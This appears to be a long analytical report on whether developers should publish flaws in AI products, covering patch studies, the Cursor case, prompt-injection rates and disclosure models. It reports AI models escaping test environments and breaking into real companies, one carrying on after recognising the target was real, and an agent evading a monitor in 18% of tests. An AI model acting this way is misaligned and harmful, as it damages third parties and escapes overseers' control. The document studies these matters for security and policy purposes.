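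Ordinary failures also suit the targeted notices that looked most promising in Blanchard and colleagues' review, because a developer can name the topics its model handles badly. Current disclaimers match the risk much less closely. Across the models Sharma and colleagues tested, 12.6% of answers about mental health had a disclaimer, but only 2.5% of answers about medication safety did. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no relation to the share that could cause harm.

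Correcting a specific falsehood can reduce its influence when a general disclaimer does not. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, that used a misleading AI-written article. In the first, on economic policy, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer changed neither people's trust in AI nor how far they relied on the article's claims. A longer explanation of why AI can be wrong lowered their trust in AI but not their reliance on the article. In the second, debunking the misinformation reduced its influence, and combining the debunking with the explanation eliminated that influence. The experiments measured only beliefs. No developer can correct every false answer individually, but a developer could publish corrections for errors that its model makes repeatedly.

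A developer that publishes failure rates should also test the model with people using it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public who worked through medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its usual resources. A patient who had seen only the 94.9% figure would have been far too confident in the result of using a model.

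## How publication changes what developers do

When a developer's unfixed flaw becomes public, customers can complain about it, journalists can write about it and rivals can use it in their advertising. This gives the developer more reason to fix the flaw. But a developer that publishes its own flaws faces the same reactions, and if its competitors stay quiet about theirs, it may disclose less next time.

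### Patching speed in ordinary software

Schneier based his claim that vendors fix flaws only under public pressure on experience and gave no figures. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect of disclosure in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using data from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked vulnerabilities. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch at any given moment if it has not already done so. Disclosure multiplied that likelihood by nearly 2.5. If the likelihood were otherwise the same every day, multiplying it by 2.5 would cut a median wait of 50 days to 20.

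Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when CERT/CC had not disclosed the vulnerability, so who publishes may matter as well as whether anyone does. A second public data set gave consistent results.

The raw data look less favourable to disclosure. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-analyses software data, used the study's records from 2001 to 2003 to plot how long vulnerabilities went unpatched. The curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The study could still be right, because public and private reports may differ in other ways. If finders report the most serious vulnerabilities privately, and vendors patch serious ones first, private reports will appear to produce quicker patches even if publicity speeds up every case. The study's estimate therefore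 depends on how well its model adjusts for such differences.

A faster patch can also be worse. The theoretical paper *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models an authority that sets the vendor's deadline, and it assumes that the deadline affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. This risk seems greater for AI models than for ordinary software, because a hurried developer can block the published wording of an attack while rewordings of it still work.

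The 2010 result may not carry over to AI, mainly because it concerns patches that vendors were able to write. If the chance of a complete fix for prompt injection is close to zero, multiplying it by 2.5 leaves it close to zero. Publicity could still push a developer to spend more on mitigations, so that attack success rates fall sooner. No study seems to have tested this by comparing how quickly the rates fall for publicised and unpublicised flaws. The 2010 result is a much better guide for bugs in the software around a model, since developers can patch them.

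### The Cursor case

Cursor is a coding tool with a built-in AI agent. In December 2025, the AI security company Mindgard found a flaw in Cursor's Windows version that let an attacker run a program on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious project. The flaw was in ordinary software, so an attacker could use it without misleading a model. Mindgard wrote in *Cursor 0day* that it reported the flaw on 15 December, the day it found it, to the address Cursor publishes for security reports.

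Mindgard waited a month for a substantive reply, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cursor's head of security then explained that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bounty programme on the HackerOne platform. Mindgard resubmitted the report, and the programme closed it the next day as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and got no answer.

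Cursor's disclosure process was working for other reports during this time, but Mindgard's report had stalled. On 13 February, Cursor published an advisory for a different flaw, which another security company had reported and Cursor had fixed.

Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026, with advice on staying safe until a fix came. It called full disclosure "the nuclear option". An unnamed spokesperson soon told the news site Dark Reading that Cursor was addressing the problem, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. On 15 July Cursor gave a fuller answer on its forum. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defended the decision to treat the report as out of scope, arguing that customers choose which projects to open. It pointed worried customers to Workspace Trust, a setting that restricts what an untrusted project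 can do. Cursor accepted that it had failed to reply to Mindgard promptly.

Mindgard countered in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that a bounty's scope determines who gets paid, which is separate from whether customers are safe. It argued that customers can share responsibility only for decisions the software lets them see, and that opening a project gave them no warning. It added that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard's argument was stronger, and Cursor's later conduct supports it. In August, Cursor announced that it had changed the software itself so that opening a malicious project no longer triggered the attack, and it told users to update to version 3.13.25 or later.

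A fix therefore followed publication within weeks, after seven months of private reports had produced none that Cursor announced. Publication may have prompted the fix, but the dates leave this uncertain. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer cited press reports in which a spokesperson said Cursor had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. If that is right, the fix may have been coming anyway, or Cursor may have known that publication was near. Mindgard's tests could not show whether the flaw was still open when it published. Its founder told The Hacker News that the newest version it had tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April, almost eleven weeks earlier. Mindgard also sells AI security testing and benefits from the attention.

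The forum thread is better evidence of how publication puts pressure on a vendor. The customer's security team stopped using Cursor when the news broke. It had trouble resuming because Cursor had published no advisory or changelog entry naming a fixed version, and security reviewers would not accept press articles instead. The customer's own tests suggested that the flaw was gone, but the reviewers still needed a statement from Cursor. Cursor did not confirm that the code had changed until it was asked in the thread, where it also promised to work on how it communicates such issues. A vendor that leaves a flaw open risks having customers suspend use of its product when the flaw is published, and Cursor prolonged the suspension by not announcing the fix.

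The flaw also received an official entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the entry to 17 July, three days after Mindgard's post, and rates the flaw as high severity. Cursor's bounty programme had at first closed the report of the flaw as merely informative.

Publicity doesn't always work this quickly. On 4 June, the security company Cymulate published similar findings about several AI coding tools. The Hacker News reports that by then GitHub had paid a bounty for the report it received and later downgraded the flaw to low severity, Google had accepted its report without releasing a patch, and OpenAI and Cursor had closed theirs. The report to Cursor concerned its command-line tool, but Cursor's August announcement covers only the main editor. So at least one of these flaws may have stayed unfixed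 after Cymulate published it.

### How the press treated a candid number

A developer that volunteers an unflattering figure has different incentives from Cursor, which did not choose to publish its flaw. Anthropic volunteered such a figure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. When the model used a web browser with thinking switched on, 31.5% of attempted prompt injections succeeded without added safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them.

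VentureBeat opened its comparison of four developers with the larger number, writing that the attacker "hijacked" the model 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. Anthropic's competitors had published no comparable figure to put in a headline. The article later said that the figure looked like a liability but was "the one solid piece of ground" in the comparison, and it praised Anthropic for reporting a coding result that had got worse since the previous model. A reader who saw only the opening would have thought worse of Anthropic than one who finished the article. It is unknown whether Anthropic lost any customers because of the number.

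The 31.5% figure was fair to quote. VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic's own products, such as its browser extension, include the safeguards, but companies that build on the bare model through its programming interface don't get them. Those companies needed the 31.5% figure more than the 0.5% figure.

Still, the press missed the result that most deserved criticism. The browser figure was an improvement, since the previous model, Opus 4.7, had failed 40.0% of the time on the same attacks. But Opus 4.8 was clearly weaker than Opus 4.7 on computer use, for which VentureBeat's article gave no figures. Anthropic reported that with safeguards and 200 attempts per goal, attackers achieved eight of 14 goals against the new model, compared with two of 14 against the old one. If coverage follows the largest number, a developer can get bad publicity for a result that improved and none for one that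 got worse.

Professional testers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the other models, but VentureBeat also described the attacker as one that "adapted in real time". Anthropic warned that such attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8, so the true rate against a determined attacker could be higher than 31.5%. The system card included this detail, but the article left it out.

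OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 drew less criticism. The company reported a robustness score (higher is better) of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors to other apps, down from 0.998 for its previous model. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat noted the fall and that OpenAI had not presented it as a regression. The two tests are not comparable, but 3.7% still looks excellent next to 31.5%.

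A developer also can't control what conclusion the press draws from a figure it publishes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18% on the test of completing suspicious tasks unnoticed, which VentureBeat summed up as Anthropic's agent evading Anthropic's monitor. Anthropic had cited the same 18% in its sabotage report to argue that a model with hidden goals would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". Both readings are defensible, because a monitor can miss 18% of single attempts and still catch most models that keep trying.

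Publishing a bad result can help a developer later. Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test with safeguards on, and Anthropic could show such a large improvement only because it had published the earlier, worse figures. If a developer had published nothing until no attacks succeeded, readers would have had to take the improvement on trust. A harder test can still produce new failures, so a headline in The Decoder was too generous in suggesting that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection.

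### When silence counts as bad news

In theory, publishing nothing should hurt a developer more than publishing a mediocre result. Economists call this argument unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Five hypothetical companies have agents that fail 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time on the same test. Buyers know the range but not which company has which rate. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 30%, for all of them, so the companies at 10% and 20% gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that the silent companies are the three worst and assume 40% for each, so the company at 30% gains by publishing too. Buyers then assume 45% for the remaining two, which gives the company at 40% a reason to publish. That leaves only the company at 50%, and buyers can now infer its rate even if it doesn't publish.

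AI markets don't work like this, mainly because each company writes its own test. If they did, the law would hardly need to require disclosure, and honest developers would lose nothing by being candid.

Suppose the company at 50% designs an easier test and truthfully reports that its agent failed it 5% of the time. Buyers who can't tell the two tests apart now rank that company first, so it no longer needs to stay silent. The company that fails 10% of the time on the hard test has the safest product but looks twice as bad, so it may regret using that test and has a reason to switch to the easy one. The comparison between 0.963 and 31.5% is uncomfortably similar, except that nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 would have done better or worse than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's browser test.

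The argument also assumes buyers know that a silent company has a result to hide, when it may never have run the test. Buyers reading Google's documents for the Gemini 3 series could not tell whether the company had a bad prompt injection rate, had a good one it saw no need to publish, or had not measured it in a comparable way. Google later had a strong result in Gray Swan's comparison, so a buyer who had assumed the worst would have been wrong about how it ranked against OpenAI.

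Forgiving companies that haven't tested creates a different problem, because a developer worried about bad results can then protect itself by not testing. VentureBeat advised buyers to treat any use of a model without a published rate as untested, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding tests. It also advised them to require in their purchasing terms that the vendor has tested against attacks adapted to the model and that someone outside the company has tried to break it, and to run their own test before using an agent.

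Large buyers have the bargaining power to bring about unravelling, in which developers disclose flaws because buyers assume the worst about those that stay silent. Individual users lack that power, so they depend on independent tests that run the same attacks on every model. These tests also remove much of the advantage developers get from staying silent.

### Anthropic's incident disclosures

Some flaws become public only because a developer looks for them and reports what it finds. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed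 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. It carried on even after recognising that the target was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when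 it concluded that the target was real.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had kept quiet, they and the public would probably never have found out that a model had been in their systems. Under a policy of disclosing only fixed flaws, Anthropic could have published once it had closed the internet connection. But closing the connection did not fix the models' behaviour, and Anthropic changed its account of that behaviour over the following weeks.

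In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, stressing that the models had acted on a false belief it had given them. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way back to the belief that they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it covered a fourth incident and judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment. Each account was less favourable to the models than the one before, which is a reason both to update accounts in public and to be careful with a developer's first explanation.

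The August post also listed what Anthropic had changed. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and resumed them once its partners agreed to safety practices. It had built a classifier that stops a model in real time when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It had also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, and a few were still off. Anthropic needed to do much of this work to fix the known incidents whether or not it published them, so it is hard to say how much publication added.

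OpenAI's disclosure had a clearer effect on Anthropic, which said the report had prompted its own review. The earliest incident Anthropic found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Arora and colleagues measured how disclosure affects the vendor whose product has the flaw, but here it led a competitor to find problems of its own. Anthropic then urged other developers to do similar reviews. In August CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported the same of Google. These reports don't establish that Anthropic's appeal led either company to look.

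### Praise and suspicion

The headlines were harsh. A typical one, in the Washington Examiner, was *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, though the article explained that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents itself. Willison (2026) wrote that such cases were "turning into something of a pattern" and called Anthropic's incidents similar to OpenAI's but less impressive.

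Social media users were divided over Anthropic's decision to share its lessons publicly, according to *海外模型巨头相继“暴雷”，AI安全不该被异化为能力秀场* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some thought the company deserved credit because it could have solved the problem quietly. Corey Quinn, co-founder of the cloud consultancy Duckbill, found it baffling that a company focused on AI safety would boast that its models commit crimes.

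The Yicai article broadened Quinn's complaint into a charge that AI companies were using safety incidents to promote their models as a generation ahead. It acknowledged that the risks are real, but argued that the companies that claim to care most about safety have the greatest need to show that frontier models are dangerous, because the danger is evidence of their technical lead.

Anthropic's incidents were poor advertising, although a report that a model broke into a company does show customers that the model is good at hacking, an ability security firms pay for. Anthropic said that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities. The Hugging Face case would have been better advertising, because OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic also gave details that an advertiser would leave out, including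 that Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after identifying it as real.

The July post did contain some more ordinary self-promotion. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed four ways its own incidents compared well with OpenAI's. Among them were that Anthropic had found its incidents through a proactive review and that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real, although the company had warned earlier in the post against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. Readers can discount such passages and still learn from the facts. If companies disclose incidents partly because it makes them look good, readers have reason to check the framing, but it also means that disclosure can benefit a company as well as harm it.

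### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Walker (2026) reported on 30 September, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had issued subpoenas. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun that summer and that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

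The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its planned share offering to investors. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Curi reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

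Anthropic and OpenAI received subpoenas after telling the public about their incidents, but this sequence doesn't establish that disclosure prompted the subpoenas. The FTC could have acted because of the incidents themselves, consumer complaints or general alarm about frontier models, and CBS News reported the demands in the context of mounting public concern about the risks. Walker connected the inquiry with scrutiny of "previously undisclosed" incidents, which could mean that the delay in disclosing them was part of the problem. In that case, earlier disclosure might have helped the companies.

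The inquiry may still discourage candour, because other developers' lawyers will react to how it looks as well as to what caused it. A lawyer who sees two companies publish incident reports in July and receive subpoenas by October may advise a client to publish less. But staying silent is also legally risky, because the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises a product as safe while hiding a known risk is more open to a charge of deception than one that has disclosed the risk publicly.

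### Criticism from OpenAI's own staff

Outsiders can judge the tests a developer reports, but they rarely know what it left out. The staff who write the reports are more likely to know. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

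Robinson's former job gives his criticism weight. But his charge of a broken culture is general, and it doesn't show that any particular report was false or left out a known risk. OpenAI's answer is equally general. Stronger controls and a slower pace might make its models safer, but readers still wouldn't know whether its safety reports include the worst problems its staff have found.

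## How publication helps attackers, and when that outweighs the benefits

People who oppose publishing unfixed flaws argue that it helps attackers learn which product to target and which route to try, so they waste less time on routes that fail. With an ordinary bug, the developer can avoid most of this harm by waiting to publish until the bug is fixed. But if a flaw has no complete fix, waiting never makes publication safe, so whatever the developer publishes may help attackers for as long as people use the product.

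Attackers also pay more attention to notices than users do. Users often miss them, as Li and colleagues found, but attackers look for this kind of information and know how to use it. A notice meant for users could therefore inform mostly attackers.

How much publishing a flaw helps attackers depends on what they would know otherwise and whether they can use the information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) includes both factors in a framework for judging whether publishing research makes misuse more or less likely. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Working exploit code widens that zone to include people with very little skill.

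### What attackers gain at each level of detail

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire published a model of when disclosure helps security. One reader, Byrden (2004), objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that the model treated disclosure as covering "every last detail", which supporters of disclosure don't recommend. The same objection applies to the argument that publication gives attackers a roadmap, because that argument is much stronger at some levels of detail than at others.

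Attackers learn almost nothing from a bare notice about a familiar danger such as prompt injection. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that warning of an obvious danger can be just as redundant for defenders. Ordinary users are the most likely to learn something from such a notice, which makes it the easiest kind of disclosure to justify.

Publishing an attack's success rate saves attackers some testing, but often not much. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. At a 20% success rate, that average is five attempts, so an attacker could learn nearly as much by trying the attack. At 0.5%, the average is 200 attempts, and publishing the rate mainly encourages attackers to try something else.

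Published attack success rates help attackers more when they are broken down by configuration. For example, Anthropic's browser results for Claude Opus 4.8 point attackers towards products built on the model without added safeguards, though the companies that make those products need the same figures.

Publishing the conditions under which attacks succeed can reveal more to attackers. Anthropic has described how a classifier hands some Claude Fable 5.1 requests to an older model, on which more attacks succeeded. An attacker who read that account could try to trigger the handover. Doing so might not help, but few attackers would have thought of trying this without the account.

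The argument that disclosure gives attackers a roadmap is strongest when the disclosure includes working examples, which anyone can copy and which may also work on competitors' models. Users gain little from these examples, since they can protect themselves without knowing an attack's exact wording.

### Describing safeguards and stress tests

A disclosure that describes a developer's defences could help attackers even if it doesn't mention any particular flaw. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should disclose much more about the models they use inside their own companies, for example to write code or run AI research. These disclosures would include which safeguards apply and whether anyone has tested the model's ability to fool its monitors. But they warn that describing specific safeguards,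 and how a developer stress-tests them, could expose weaknesses. The readers they worry about include misaligned models, which might use such information to evade monitoring.

They distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. Disclosing that a company trains its model on a written set of principles generally reveals no vulnerability, but explaining how a classifier or an internal monitor is set up might reveal one. For safeguards, they recommend publishing a high-level summary and giving the details only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

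Hiding the details of safeguards has a drawback, because outsiders who study them also find flaws. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein had private access, so the case is better evidence for giving skilled outsiders access than for publishing the design to everyone.

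Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosure could expose weaknesses, but they cite no attack that began with a developer's own disclosure. The best-known disclosures of flaws in AI products don't include an example either. Researchers were already demonstrating attacks on Google's Antigravity when its page of known issues drew attention, an outside company published the flaw in Cursor, and OpenAI released its demonstration against Atlas after shipping an update. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because someone whose agent leaks their files will seldom find out whether the attacker had read a developer's disclosure.

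### Attacks after disclosure in ordinary software

There is much better evidence for ordinary software, where researchers can date a disclosure and count the attacks before and after it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, computers set up only to attract attacks. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so hostile traffic is fairly easy to identify. The researchers recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. At any given time, each vulnerability was secret, public without a patch, or patched. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities.

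The researchers first compared how attacks changed when a vulnerability became public with how they changed for vulnerabilities that stayed secret. In that comparison, publication without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. The increase fell to 0.11 when they used a regression to adjust for lasting differences between vulnerabilities. Secret vulnerabilities averaged 0.55 attacks a day, so the two estimates are increases of roughly 135% and 20%.

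Even the smaller rise of 0.11 could easily be due to chance, because it is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09. In the raw averages, secret vulnerabilities attracted slightly more attacks than public ones without a patch. The study suggests that publication increases attacks, but it doesn't establish by how much. It also counts attempts on computers whose owners took no precautions, so it can't show how many attacks users avoided because they had heard of the flaw.

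One of the study's findings bears on fixed-only disclosure. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a vulnerability became public without a patch, but only 16 days after one became public with a patch. The researchers inferred that patches help attackers by revealing what was wrong. Vendors may also have hurried to patch the vulnerabilities attackers found most attractive, which would produce the same pattern.

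Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found a much larger effect. They looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before the public knows about it, in data that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million real computers. They found 18 vulnerabilities exploited in this way, and the number of attacks on them rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure.

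The study can't attribute the whole rise to disclosure, even though the upper figure makes disclosure look disastrous. The researchers switched measures at disclosure, from downloads of the malicious files to detections by antivirus software. All 18 vulnerabilities had working exploits before disclosure, so attackers had less to do than they would with a newly announced flaw that had no exploit. Some disclosures may also have happened because attacks were already spreading.

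Bilge and Dumitras also showed how secrecy can harm users. The zero-day attacks they found had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest had lasted 30 months. During that time users had almost no defence. Before disclosure, though, 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data. Disclosure therefore seems to have turned attacks on a few chosen targets into attacks on everyone who had not yet protected themselves.

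Attackers may also hurry when they expect disclosure. In 2011, whoever attacked the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the vulnerability became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as possible. Disclosure shortens an exploit's useful life, which also makes it worth less to buyers.

The study closest to the choice between disclosure policies is *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), which compared vulnerabilities that finders published immediately with ones they first reported privately. Immediate publication made a first attack more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population. The effect was larger when many other vulnerabilities were coming out, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. But the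 total volume of attacks was about the same under both policies.

In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra described their analysis of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Attacks started and ended sooner under full disclosure, which they took as a sign that firms had put countermeasures in place earlier and attackers had moved on. They cautioned that the results don't necessarily favour limited disclosure. An earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks overall when disclosure was immediate.

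This result is encouraging for flaws that users can do something about. It is less encouraging for prompt injection, because attacks ended sooner only once countermeasures had made them ineffective. If no effective countermeasure exists, publication could make attacks start earlier without making them end sooner. The study also compared two policies that both lead to publication, so it has no data on flaws that vendors never announce.

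### How AI shortens the time to attack

These studies date from when people had to write exploits themselves. AI can now do much of that work, which strengthens the roadmap argument because attackers can use a disclosure sooner, but also weakens it because they depend on the disclosure less.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of public but unpatched vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5, the open-source models tested and commercial scanners exploited none. In a follow-up, teams of agents exploited vulnerabilities that nobody had published. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, and closed models' advantage over open ones has since shrunk. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites an October 2026 Epoch AI report titled "Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch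 gap". The patch gap is the time between a fix coming out and users installing it. Nobody can cut off an attacker's access to an open-weight model once the attacker has downloaded it.

Even before AI made exploitation easier, attackers often had a gap to exploit between a patch and its disclosure. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI security agents and European law, cites research on open-source software that found a median gap of 36 days. In the same research, 23% of exploits appeared within a week and half within a month. The paper also cites industry reports that the time to exploitation has fallen sharply, with attacks often starting before or at the same time as disclosure.

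*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that building an exploit used to cost about the same however many people used the software, so attackers concentrated on widely used programs. AI agents lower that fixed cost, which exposes obscure and poorly maintained software too. Obscurity had given small AI companies some protection, and many of them have no channel for receiving reports of flaws.

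Faster exploits also make it riskier to announce a fixed flaw, because attackers can use the announcement against users who haven't updated. This matters for a policy that treats publication as safe once a flaw is fixed. OpenAI can change ChatGPT on its own servers, so everyone gets the fix at once. But Cursor's customers had to install an update, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model may never replace their copy.

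Staying silent after a fix would not protect these users for long, as Project Zero concluded when it dropped its grace period. An announcement at least gives them a reason to update. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by updating products automatically and withholding working examples of the attack until most users have updated.

AI speeds up attacks on models as well as on code. Real attackers may not have a tool as good as Gray Swan's automated attacker, but anyone who has one can find wordings that work without waiting for someone to publish them.

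### Models of when secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain why experts disagree so completely about secrecy, and when each side is right. His post announcing the model, *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasted the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the military one that loose lips sink ships. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise his answer, openness suits open-source software because flaws in it are hard to hide and programmers respond to news of a flaw by improving the code. An army gains little by publishing a map of its minefield because it has little to learn from outsiders.

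One factor in the model is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire ranks such factors as high or low without putting numbers on them. Someone attacking a chatbot can learn a lot, because they see each reply at once and can change a few words and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. Keeping the chatbot's weaknesses secret therefore protects it poorly. An attacker learns much less from a monitor that silently records suspicious behaviour, which is a good reason to keep the monitor's details private.

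The honeypot study by Arora and colleagues includes a simple model of the attacker's decision. An attacker can launch up to κ attacks. Each costs *c*, and each success is worth ρ. A share *n* of computers have the vulnerability, and users have patched a share θ of those. The attacker also has to pay *C*₀ once to develop or obtain an exploit. Attacking is worthwhile if

κ[ρ*n*(1 − θ) − *c*] > *C*₀

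Publication increases attacks by making more attackers aware of the flaw, and it can also do so by lowering *C*₀. It can also lead users to take precautions, which lowers *n*, or to install a patch, which raises θ. For a flaw with no patch, θ stays at zero, so publication can help only through precautions. But *C*₀ is already small for prompt injection, since an exploit can be a paragraph of text. A notice or a success rate can hardly lower it further, although a published attack string can.

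*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, examines how long an authority should make an embargo last to minimise the total cost to society. According to the honeypot study, an earlier version of this work found that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that the authority should instead shorten the embargo to make the vendor deliver its patch sooner.

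That result supports embargoes with deadlines for ordinary software. It is weaker evidence for them when the vendor cannot fix the flaw, because a deadline then cannot make a patch arrive sooner. The deadline still limits how long users are unaware of the flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting the habits of computer security. They argued that disclosure works well for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and it reaches users easily. Publication helps defenders less when any of these conditions fails. They cited a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

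They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They were mainly concerned about research that criminals could turn against society, such as voice cloning. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Such deception is hard to prevent because people are used to recognising each other by voice, and that habit is not easy to change.

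Flaws in a developer's own product are a different case. The developer can update a hosted model for every user at once, which is one of the conditions that favour publication. But a weakness such as prompt injection is part of how the technology works, which counts against publication. The framework therefore gives no general answer for AI flaws, though it suggests that publication is easier to justify for a bug in the software around a model than for a weakness in the model itself.

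Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do. If every developer published detailed success rates for attacks, attackers could look for the weakest product, but buyers could also avoid it.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

An example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. Suppose that the harm from a flaw is proportional to how exposed users are, how many attacks there are, and how long the flaw stays open. Publication cuts exposure by a fraction *u*, raises attacks by a fraction *g* and shortens the open period by a fraction *s*. It reduces harm if

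(1 − *u*)(1 + *g*)(1 − *s*) < 1

The table shows the largest rise in attacks that publication can cause before it does more harm than good.

| Cut in users' exposure | Flaw stays open just as long | Open period 20% shorter | Open period 60% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% | 150% |
| 5% | 5% | 32% | 163% |
| 20% | 25% | 56% | 213% |

If publication doesn't bring a fix any closer, its benefit depends on how much users reduce their exposure. If they cut it by 20%, attacks can rise by up to 25% before harm increases. If they cut it by only 5%, attacks can rise by about 5%. Many people ignore warnings, so the smaller cut may often be more realistic for a notice aimed at individuals. An organisation that switches off a risky feature for all its staff could cut its exposure much further.

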